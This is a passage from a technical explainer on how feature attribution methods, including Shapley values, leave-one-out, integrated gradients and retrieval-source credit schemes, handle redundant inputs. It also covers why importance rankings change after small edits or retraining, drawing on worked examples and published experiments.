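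The same pattern appears when researchers divide credit among AI agents. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents give the same perfect answer, which is worth 14 points whether one agent gives it or all three do. The Shapley value gives each agent 14/3 points, and leave-one-out gives each zero. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that $m$ identical solution attempts by a language model each get $1/m$ of their joint value. That joint value grows slowly with the number of copies because the paper measures it with a logarithm.

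In the three-input model, a copy takes credit only from its twin, and $x_3$ keeps its 0.4. That is a special feature of a model that adds its two parts together. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that an exact duplicate can also change the scores of other features. Let $\Delta(A, S)$ be what feature $A$ adds to the set $S$. With two features $A$ and $B$, the Shapley value of $A$ is

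$$\phi(A) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A, \varnothing) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta(A, \{B\}).$$

After the addition of an exact copy of $B$, it becomes

$$\phi(A) = \tfrac{1}{3}\Delta(A, \varnothing) + \tfrac{2}{3}\Delta(A, \{B\}).$$

The second term gains weight because at least one of two copies is more likely to come before $A$ than a single copy would be.

The spam filter from the last section flags messages that contain "prize" and either "claim" or "click". In a message with only "prize" and "claim", each word gets a score of 1/2. If the sender adds "click", the score for "prize" rises to 2/3, while "claim" and "click" get 1/6 each, or 1/3 combined. With $k$ interchangeable words, "prize" would get $k/(k+1)$ and the others would share the remaining $1/(k+1)$, so adding more of these words makes them look less important, even as a group.

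Treating all the copies as one feature would restore the original scores, but someone has to decide what counts as a copy. Kumar and colleagues imagine a sensitive feature and an apparently harmless one whose values always match. Two fairness audits of the same model would then produce different numbers if only one counted the harmless feature separately.

### Redundancy and joint necessity get the same scores

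If a model computes $x_1$ AND $x_2$, it needs both inputs, so neither is redundant. Yet their Shapley values are the same as for $x_1$ OR $x_2$, where either input is enough.

| Model | $x_1$ alone | Leave-one-out score of $x_1$ | Shapley value of $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ OR $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When inputs are added one at a time, the first gets all the credit in an OR and the last gets it all in an AND. Each input is equally likely to be first or last, so averaging over orders gives each one 1/2 in both functions. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives 1/2 in all three cases if the AND is written as $x_1x_2$.

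The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the output, because removing either input switches off an AND, but switching off an OR requires removing both. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the other two columns, so reporting those columns separately would show which case applies. Interaction scores, covered in a later section, measure the difference directly.

### The impossibility theorem and its limits

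The OR and the AND are hand-picked models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result, but on the different question of how a model responds when one input changes slightly. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the predicted risk of default.

The theorem applies to any scoring method that is complete, so that its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and also linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get from its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

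1. The input takes continuous values around its present one, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the small interval that the question is about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behavior in question inside that interval with simple piecewise-linear behavior outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

Now suppose a user has two hypotheses about the model's behavior near $x$, such as "rising" and "falling", and applies some rule to the scores to choose between them. Specificity is the probability that the rule correctly keeps the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly switches to the second, both for the least favorable model. For every possible rule,

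$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with a specificity and a sensitivity of one half each, so no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result.

When a model has a single input and the baseline is zero, completeness forces that input's score to be $f(x) - f(0)$. Suppose one model is rising at $x = 1$ and another is falling there, but both have $f(0) = 0.5$ and $f(1) = 1$. The input gets a score of 0.5 in both models. The score depends only on the model's values at $x$ and at the baseline, so it doesn't show whether the model is rising or falling near $x$. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

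A positive score therefore doesn't show that raising an input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't show that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found a published study of cancer trials in which Shapley values close to zero were taken to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment.

The theorem does not depend on redundancy. It assumes continuous inputs, so it doesn't cover a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs that take more than a few values. For on/off inputs, the comparison of OR and AND supports a similar conclusion, because removing one input can have opposite effects even when the Shapley values are identical.

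The theorem is about methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, but later papers sometimes overstate it. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements.

It also leaves several options open. Every common method recovers a linear model correctly, and knowledge about the training data or the learning algorithm could narrow the set of possible models. For sufficiently small changes to an input, the plain gradient does tell sensitive models from insensitive ones. One can also run the model repeatedly with different values of the input. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, then $n$ random trials within a range $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

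$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and without false alarms. To detect a 1% change in output within a 5% change in one input, with $L = 1$, five trials give a probability of about 92%. The cost rises steeply when inputs have to be changed together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 trials for ten pixels.

A worst-case guarantee might matter little in practice, so the researchers also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the true slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In almost all tests, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting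 the direction of a feature's effect and at finding the features with large effects. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

### Correlated inputs: conditional or interventional

The two copies in the three-input model are redundant because the model accepts either. Inputs can also be redundant because they go together in the data, even if the model reads only one of them. Whether the unread one deserves credit depends on how the Shapley value fills in missing features. Sarpong and Commey set out the two main definitions:

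$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $X$ is a random example from the data, $x_S$ holds the known values of the features in $S$, and $\bar S$ is the set of missing features. The conditional version fills in missing values that are likely given the known ones. The interventional version, also called marginal, draws the missing values without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation between the two.

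*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) compares interventional and conditional Shapley values on the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Let $x_1$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $x_2$ agree with it 90% of the time, and suppose both are 1. The output is 1 and its average is 0.5, so the two inputs' scores must sum to 0.5. The interventional version gives all of it to $x_1$. In the conditional version, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9. $x_2$ gets half of that increase, 0.2, and $x_1$ gets the remaining 0.3. If the two inputs always agreed, the conditional version would give each of them 0.25.

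Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use causal theory to argue that the interventional version is correct, because dropping a feature means acting on one of the model's inputs, which does not change the others. They note that the SHAP software computed interventional averages as an approximation to conditional ones, and conclude that it was right to use interventional averages but wrong to justify them as an approximation.

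Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. For a loan applicant, they favor interventional scores. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then set the highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The test favors interventional scores almost by design, because in a linear model the score exactly equals the change this replacement causes, but that is also the change an applicant would want to know about.

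"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends conditional scores for biological discovery. Its experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The paper trained a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, to predict the response. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because conditional scores also credited true causes that the model had skipped. Switching to Elastic Net, a related method that uses several genes from a correlated group, spread the credit even with interventional scores.

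In both cases the interventional score is more faithful, because it reflects what the given model uses. Conditional scores can still be useful. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). Conditional scores gave BMI some of the credit anyway. An auditor could use conditional scores to check whether a model relies on substitutes for a feature that its developers deliberately left out, although a simple check of correlations would also work.

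Each version also has a practical weakness. Exact conditional scores for $d$ features require a separate distribution for each of the $2^d$ subsets, so analysts have to model the data as well as explain the model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes interventional scores as much simpler to estimate, but breaking the correlations produces impossible examples. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. An interventional method will feed the model combinations that violate this rule, which it never saw in training. They cite Slack and colleagues, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that the explanations look fair.

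### Scoring repeated passages by their unique information

Prompts often contain the same information several times, because instructions are repeated and search systems return overlapping documents. Methods that score whole passages can usually leave out a passage and rerun the model on the shorter prompt, so they don't have to fill in missing values. They still need a rule for how much credit to give each passage that repeats the same information.

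Sengupta and colleagues propose to score each passage by the information it adds to all the others. If $C_i$ is a passage, $C_{\setminus i}$ is the rest of the context and $\hat T$ is the model's output, the raw score is the conditional mutual information

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; \hat T \mid C_{\setminus i}).$$

This measures how much better one could predict the output from the whole context than from the context without $C_i$. It is zero if the rest of the context already determines everything that $C_i$ reveals about the output. The final score, which they call RISE, is each passage's share of the total:

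$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j \Delta_j + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Mutual information is an average over many contexts, so it has to be estimated from a sample and doesn't directly describe a single prompt.

The proof that exact duplicates both score zero undermines Sengupta and colleagues' claim that the first person in their café example should get most of the credit for the left turn. The first two people give the same directions, so both score zero. Sengupta and colleagues also argue that the third person adds nothing once the first has spoken. All three raw scores are therefore zero, and RISE has no credit to divide. Leave-one-out has the same problem, because both methods measure what would be lost if one passage were removed and the rest stayed.

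The proof about duplicates also contradicts the paper's claim that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged. Suppose an answer settles two independent yes-or-no questions, and each of two passages determines one of them. Each passage contributes one bit of information, so each has a RISE score of 1/2. Now add an exact copy of the first passage. The copy is redundant in the paper's sense because it adds no information to the original two. But it also makes the first passage redundant, so the first passage's score falls from 1/2 to 0 and the second's rises to 1. The claim does hold for padding that is unrelated to both the passages and the answer, but not for repeated passages, which the method was designed to handle.

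Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If text order is used in place of causal order, the first statement of a fact gets all the credit and later repetitions get none, as the café example calls for. However, swapping two identical passages would also swap their scores, and a language model may not have used the first one.

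Sengupta and colleagues tested RISE with GPT-2 on questions from SQuAD. They duplicated, paraphrased or reordered parts of the prompt and scored only cases in which the output stayed the same. These experiments don't show that RISE improves on leave-one-out.

| Method | Agreement between rankings (higher is better) | Splitting of credit among duplicates (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.68 | 0.29 |
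| RISE | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Removing parts of the prompt | 0.81 | 0.73 |

RISE had the least stable rankings of the three, although the abstract describes its explanations as more stable than those of removal-based methods. The researchers say its rankings change because it is designed to move credit away from copies, but it also did worse than attention on splitting. In a breakdown by type of change, splitting for RISE is only 0.06 to 0.10, and the paper doesn't explain how those figures fit with the 0.50.

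A second test, with 30 examples, compared removing the top-ranked passages with removing the bottom-ranked ones. RISE and leave-one-out had the same average (3.79) and standard deviation (5.48). They also had identical results for splitting credit between overlapping passages. The simplest explanation is that RISE, as implemented there, was leave-one-out or something equivalent.

In one illustrative prompt, removal gave 92% of the credit to the question, while a lightweight version of RISE gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues count this in favor of RISE, arguing that any answer needs a question, but the question isn't evidence for a particular answer. That distinction is reasonable but isn't part of the formula. A set of passages rarely determines which question someone will ask about them, so the question should carry much unique information.

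### Crediting overlapping sources for an answer

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Users want to know which document an answer came from, and publishers want to be paid for its use. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents. It acknowledges that one of its steps treats the documents as independent, which is unrealistic because documents found for the same query tend to overlap.

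Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common the overlap is within long documents. In a sample from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about reports, papers and slides, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the location marked as correct. A typical case is a sentence that repeats a value from a chart. Among questions about financial reports, the share was 54%. A language model made the annotations, and two people who reviewed a sample found that it had missed some copies.

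The researchers then hid the marked location and checked whether four models still answered correctly. The table covers questions the models had answered correctly with nothing hidden.

| Model | Fact has a copy, marked location hidden | Fact has a copy, all known locations hidden | No known copy, marked location hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% | 20.4% |
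| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% | 11.4% |

For 41% to 56% of the answers where the input held another copy of the fact, hiding one location made the fact look unnecessary, but hiding every known location changed the answer. These percentages come from only 25 to 32 questions per model. Some answers stayed the same even with every known location hidden, because the value was still visible elsewhere, such as in a logo.

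The paper also tests ContextCite, a popular method that removes random parts of the context many times and fits a weighted sum to the results. When the fact had a copy, the marked passage scored about a third as much as it did without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies together scored about as much as a single passage with no copy. The method divides credit the same way in the three-input model. If every trial keeps each input with probability one half, $x_1$ matters only in the half of the trials without $x_2$, and its fitted weight is 0.3.

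Scoring all copies of a fact together avoids splitting credit among them, but requires finding them. Yuan and colleagues used a vision-language model to search for copies automatically. Hiding the copies it found closed 78% of the gap between the effect of hiding one location and that of hiding all known locations, even though the search found only about half of the pages with copies. Hiding copies cannot show which one the model used, however. If two passages state the same fact, hiding either one alone leaves the answer intact and hiding both removes it, whichever the model used.

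Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, set that question aside and divide credit by how well each source supports the answer. Their aim is to pay publishers. A language model breaks the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources $I$ is

$$U(I) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in I} v_{i,j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of key point $j$ and $v_{i,j}$ is the support that source $i$ gives it. Only the best source for each point counts. If support is either 0 or 1, the maximum is an OR, so two copies of a point with weight 0.6 and one source for a point with weight 0.4 get 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, as before.

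Using the maximum also makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Suppose two sources support a point at 0.9 and 0.6. They share the first 0.6 equally, and the stronger source gets the remaining 0.3, for totals of 0.6 and 0.3. Once the sources are rated, the method only has to sort the ratings and add up these shares, without testing subsets of sources. On MuSiQUE questions that require combining two facts, the overlap between the top-ranked sources and human relevance labels was 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method used 5.4% as many tokens as a full Shapley calculation.

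Splitting credit equally among copies creates a problem when credit determines payment. Two publishers with the same fact each get half of the credit for it, but if one of them posts the article on a second site, there are three copies and that publisher gets two thirds. The formula also gives no extra value to a fact that independent sources confirm, because the maximum stays the same. Patel and colleagues leave rewarding such confirmation to future work.

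Leave-one-out would remove the incentive to post copies, but it would pay neither publisher, because it rewards only what no other source provides. The Shapley value also favors such sources, though less strictly. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) considers it an advantage that a niche document gets a high value when it alone can answer a rare query. For choosing which passages to keep in a prompt, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) finds leave-one-out reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate than Shapley values. Similar effects appear among search methods. In *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), the best combination often included a weaker method, such as BM25, which matches keywords, possibly because the strongest methods overlapped.

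The model may have learned the same fact in training that an input supplies, and none of these methods can address that redundancy. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal scores can distinguish answers that come from a retrieved passage from answers that come from the model's memory. It used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer from a passage scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from memory, so 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out reached 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context reached 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite, tested on one model, reached 0.507.

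According to the paper, this happens because removing a passage withdraws support from every possible answer at once, instead of making the model choose between the passage's answer and its own. The three-input model suggests another reason. If the passage is $x_1$ and the model's memory is $x_2$, removing the passage changes little whichever one the model used, and editing the prompt cannot remove $x_2$.

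## Rankings that change after a small edit or a new training run

All the scores in the last section came from one model and one input. In practice, people reword inputs and engineers retrain models, and either change can reorder an importance ranking while the output stays the same.

### One deleted word can reorder the others

Feng and colleagues saw this when they applied input reduction to a SQuAD question. The accompanying paragraph describes a contest, sponsored by QuickBooks, in which Death Wish Coffee beat nine other contenders to win a free advertisement. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The method first removed "contest". Of the remaining words, "advertisement" had the highest leave-one-out score and "QuickBooks" the lowest, so the method removed "QuickBooks" next. After that, "advertisement" had the lowest score.

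Deleting "QuickBooks" hardly affected the output, so the word had the lowest score, but the deletion greatly changed the other words' scores. In the paper's terms, the model had low first-order sensitivity to "QuickBooks" and high second-order sensitivity. Deleting a low-scoring word may therefore change the heatmap even when it doesn't change the answer.

Redundancy is enough to cause jumps of this kind. In "The film was dull and tedious", both adjectives score about zero, but if someone deletes "tedious", the score of "dull" leaps to the top. In general, with $u(S)$ again the output from the inputs in $S$ and $D$ the full set, deleting input $j$ changes the leave-one-out score of input $i$ by

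$$u(D \setminus \{i\}) + u(D \setminus \{j\}) - u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i,j\}).$$

The expression is symmetric in $i$ and $j$, so deleting either of two inputs that can stand in for each other raises the other's score by the same amount. In the model $0.6\,(x_1 \text{ OR } x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ from the last section, this increase is 0.6 and moves the remaining copy from the bottom of the ranking to the top. With ten copies, the scores wouldn't change until nine were deleted.

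In the QuickBooks example, "advertisement" fell in the ranking instead of rising. Redundancy could explain this if the scores of other words rose past it, but not if its own score collapsed. In that case, the formula implies that the model was more confident without both words than without "advertisement" alone, so "QuickBooks" must have lowered the model's confidence once "advertisement" was missing. One possible reason is that "QuickBooks" is itself a name in the paragraph and drew the model toward a different answer.

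### Fragile heatmaps for images

Researchers had already found unstable heatmaps in image classifiers, though mostly by trying to produce them. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for tiny changes to a photograph that would alter its heatmap as much as possible without changing the predicted label. They limited how much any pixel could change. In a photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. The network still recognized the truck, and a person would see no difference.

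Their explanation rests on second derivatives. The Hessian $H$ is a table whose entry $H_{ij}$ gives the rate at which the slope for input $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. Adding a small change $\delta$ to the input changes the slopes by about $H\delta$. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so gradients never move. The simplest model with movable gradients is a weighted sum passed through a curve, $g(w \cdot x)$, where the relative change in each slope is

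$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)\, g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}.$$

If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If the $d$ weights are equal in size and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is $\sqrt{d}$, so many changes too small to see can add up to a large one. As this predicts, Ghorbani and colleagues found that small CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than larger ImageNet ones. But the formula gives the same relative change for every input, so in this simple model all the scores grow or shrink together and the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change only in a more complicated network, where changing one input affects some slopes more than others.

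Deliberate attacks are a security problem because someone could use them to hide what a model relies on. Random changes are more informative about everyday use, where nobody chooses edits to move the heatmap. As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 brightness levels in 512 ImageNet images. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from gradients, integrated gradients or the related method DeepLIFT.

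Yet the random noise barely changed the overall shape of the heatmaps. Redundancy probably explains much of this contrast. Neighboring pixels carry nearly the same information, so noise can replace one with another in the ranking without moving the highlighted region. The noise therefore matters little to someone who reads the heatmap as a picture, but it changes most of the list of top pixels.

The QuickBooks shift resembles the random noise more than the attack. Feng and colleagues point out that they only removed the word that mattered least and did not optimize anything to move the heatmap.

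Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, found that importance scores can change even when the network's behavior does not. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, with black pixels stored as 0 and white ones as 1. They then made a second version for images stored on a scale from −1 to 0. To compensate for the shift $m$ in the pixel values, they changed only the constants that the first layer adds to its sums, from $b$ to $b - w \cdot m$. The two networks had the same weights and gave the same outputs for every digit.

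Plain gradients were also identical in the two versions, but multiplying the gradient by the input, as the gradient score does, gave different heatmaps. A white pixel has the value 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, so its score changes from the gradient itself to zero. A black pixel's score changes from zero to minus the gradient. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gave different heatmaps. Using a black image as the baseline fixed this for the constant shift, because the baseline shifted with the pixels. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkered pattern instead of a constant, checkered boxes appeared in the integrated gradients heatmaps with every baseline they tried.

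### The same text classifier, trained twice

Retraining changes the model, so some change in the ranking is understandable. To measure how much, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Each classifier consisted of a pretrained Transformer, such as BERT or RoBERTa, and a small untrained network that turned its output into a label. Both classifiers in a pair started from the same Transformer, so only the small network's starting values differed. The classifiers judged the sentiment of financial headlines, single sentences from movie reviews and full movie reviews, or predicted people's professions from their biographies.

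The two classifiers in a pair gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts. On a sample of those texts, Zafar and colleagues listed the top quarter of the tokens for each classifier and divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on either. One movie-review sentence praises "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". Both classifiers called it positive, but their six-token lists shared only "at" and "yarn". The first list also had "substance", "rather", "coloring" and "movie", while the second had "heart", "suspense" and the two halves of "deftly". The overlap was two out of ten distinct tokens, or 20%. For another sentence, the two lists contained the same tokens.

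The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of Transformer and dataset. The last column compares a trained classifier with one whose small network on top was not trained.

| Scoring method | Overlap, two trained classifiers | Overlap, trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 69% |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
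| Shapley values, estimated from samples | 65% | 29% |

Two lists of equal length with an overlap of 56% share about 72% of their tokens, while two random lists would have an overlap of only about 14%. The rankings therefore agreed considerably, but a reader would often see different words highlighted after a routine retraining. The second column is more troubling for the gradient methods, because their rankings for a trained classifier agreed about as well with those for an untrained classifier as with those for another trained one. All these classifiers started from the same pretrained Transformers, which probably account for much of the agreement. Shapley values did distinguish the trained classifiers from the untrained ones.

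Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause, because several words in a review may praise the movie. Their figures offer little support for this. Full reviews averaged 227 words and single sentences 19, so the reviews should contain more redundant praise and have less stable rankings. But the overlap was no lower for reviews than for sentences, at about 65% and 64% for Shapley values and 63% and 53% for integrated gradients. This comparison is not conclusive, since lists of 57 tokens may agree better than lists of five for reasons unrelated to redundancy.

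Retraining does not always change the ranking. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compared 100 language models that all reached 100% test accuracy on a simple task and found that their explanations were nearly identical. The explanations became slightly less stable when the researchers shuffled the words in the sentences.

Agreement between training runs can also come from the scoring method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) examined models that were trained on randomized data and were no more accurate than chance. The top-ranked tokens still followed a reproducible pattern across runs with different random seeds. Plain gradients showed the strongest bias toward certain positions in the text in five of six comparisons. A stable ranking may therefore reflect the method's bias more than anything the models learned.

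### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Caraker and colleagues prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. Their scores are averages over a whole dataset, such as the average size of a column's Shapley values, whereas most of the rankings above explain a single output. They define three properties:

1. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input $j$ above input $k$ whenever the model's score for $j$ is higher.
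2. A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model under consideration.
3. A ranking is complete if it puts one of every two inputs above the other, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients, which is about scores adding up.

The proof relies on one assumption about correlated inputs, called the Rashomon property. For any two inputs $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one good model must score $j$ higher and another must score $k$ higher. Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and used it in 2001 for cases where different models describe the same data equally well.

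Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful. Because it is complete, it ranks one of the two inputs above the other, say $j$ above $k$. Because it is stable, it ranks $j$ above $k$ for every model, including the one that scores $k$ higher. But a ranking faithful to that model must put $k$ above $j$. This is a contradiction, so no such ranking exists.

The proof is short because it assumes that two models rank the inputs in contradictory orders, and no single ranking can agree with both. Most of the work is in showing that such models exist. Suppose two columns of a table are statistically alike, so that exchanging them leaves every relationship in the data unchanged. Then the model $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is exactly as accurate as $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$, which ranks the two inputs in the opposite order. Swapping the two inputs in any model that scores them differently likewise produces an equally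 accurate model with the opposite order. The swapped model belongs to the same family of models unless that family has a built-in preference for certain columns.

If the training procedure has no such preference either, each training run is equally likely to produce either order of the two inputs, so any fixed order disagrees with half of the models. This assumes that exact ties almost never happen, which Caraker and colleagues support only with an informal argument.

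They list zero correlation as a way to avoid the problem, but the mirror-image argument doesn't depend on correlation. Correlation matters because it makes lopsided models nearly as accurate as balanced ones. Suppose the true weights are both 0.5, and the inputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. The lopsided model above then adds $0.32(1 - \rho)$ to the average squared error. This is 0.32 for uncorrelated inputs but only 0.0064 at a correlation of 0.98, too little for most tests to detect. Uncorrelated inputs of equal importance could also swap ranks between runs, but only by small margins.

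Real inputs are rarely perfect twins, so what matters is how different they are. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference between the two scores over many training runs, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. If the difference varies roughly normally, the probability that a run reverses the usual order is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 44% when $\Delta$ is 0.15 times $\sigma$, 16% when they are equal, and about 2% when $\Delta$ is twice $\sigma$.

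The paper's experiments give conflicting results on how much the true effects of two inputs must differ for their ranking to be stable. In one table, the order flips 48% of the time when the inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2. In a separate test with the same correlation and difference, the order never flips.

### Boosted trees, Lasso, neural networks and random forests

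The gap between the importance scores of two nearly identical inputs depends on how the model learns. Caraker and colleagues compare four kinds of model by the ratio of the higher score to the lower one.

| Model | Ratio of the two scores | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | $1/(1-\rho^2)$, in theory | Each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones |
| Lasso | Infinite | It keeps one input and sets the other to zero |
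| Neural network | No general formula | It depends on the random starting weights |
| Random forest | Approaches 1 as trees are added | The trees train independently |

A boosted model adds small decision trees one after another. If the first tree splits on $x_1$, it captures most of the signal that $x_1$ and $x_2$ share, so later trees gain little from splitting on $x_2$. A different random seed may favor $x_2$ instead. The formula gives a ratio of 5.3 for a correlation of 0.9, but it assumes that each tree extracts all of the available signal and that scores are proportional to the number of splits. In the paper's experiments at that correlation, the favored input had only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits as the other, depending on tree depth.

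The infinite ratio for Lasso is also a worst case, because Lasso can keep both inputs if each adds some information. Ordinary Lasso training involves no random choices, so the favored input usually changes only when the data change.

In a random forest, each tree trains on its own random sample of the data, so an input favored by chance in one tree has no advantage in the next. Over many trees, two equally useful inputs receive almost the same score. This makes the scores more informative, but the ranking is still unstable because which of two nearly equal scores is higher depends on chance. A reader who sees only the order will miss the near-tie.

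### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 columns of measurements. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Two other columns with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance flipped only 2% of the time. On loan data from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable. For example, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much as credit history.

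On the cancer data, importance rankings were less stable for neural networks than for boosted trees. A pair of inputs counted as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. By that measure, 87% of the 435 pairs were unstable for neural networks and 37% for boosted trees. Part of the 37% arose because each run also used different test data, and it fell to 23% when the test data was held fixed.

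The broadest measurement is a survey of 77 public datasets, with 20 boosted-tree models for each. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 was unstable by the same 10% standard. One unstable pair anywhere in the ranking was enough for a dataset to count, even if both inputs were near the bottom, so the paper's introduction is wrong to describe the result as the most important feature changing in 68% of datasets. Datasets with more columns also have more pairs, and so more chances to count. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 columns and 93% for those with 20 or more.

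Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because with only 20 models the survey would miss about two thirds of the pairs whose true rate is exactly 10%. But by their own calculation, a pair with a true rate of 5% also has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck, so a dataset with ten such independent pairs would have a better than even chance of counting as unstable. The survey also used boosted trees that each trained on random samples of the rows and columns. In a separate test without such sampling, all 50 models trained on the same data gave identical rankings.

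A simulation of loan decisions shows how the problem could affect individuals. The researchers generated 10,000 applications in which salary, bonus and three other kinds of income were correlated, and trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, the main reason given for the denial would have depended on which model the lender used. The reason switched most often between salary and bonus.

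Caraker and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small Transformer, on movie-review sentiment with five random seeds. They scored each token by the average attention it received from the rest of the model and checked whether neighboring tokens kept the same order across the five models. The order changed for 14.5% of neighboring pairs, including "not" and "bad", whose order affects what a reader would think the model had understood. A pair counted as unstable if even one model ordered it differently. The full rankings were still very similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.956. Training for three times as long gave the same 14.5%.

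When the researchers instead added random noise to one model's weights, 88% of pairs were unstable. They interpret this result as reflecting the full range of equally good models, but random noise, unlike training, does nothing to keep the models equally good.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover the token results, as the paper acknowledges. Attention weights are not Shapley values, and tokens don't form correlated groups the way table columns do. The short proof would work for any score if two models ranked a pair of inputs in opposite orders. But the mirror-image argument for expecting such reversals doesn't carry over to tokens, because it requires inputs that can be swapped, and swapping "not" and "bad" produces a different sentence.

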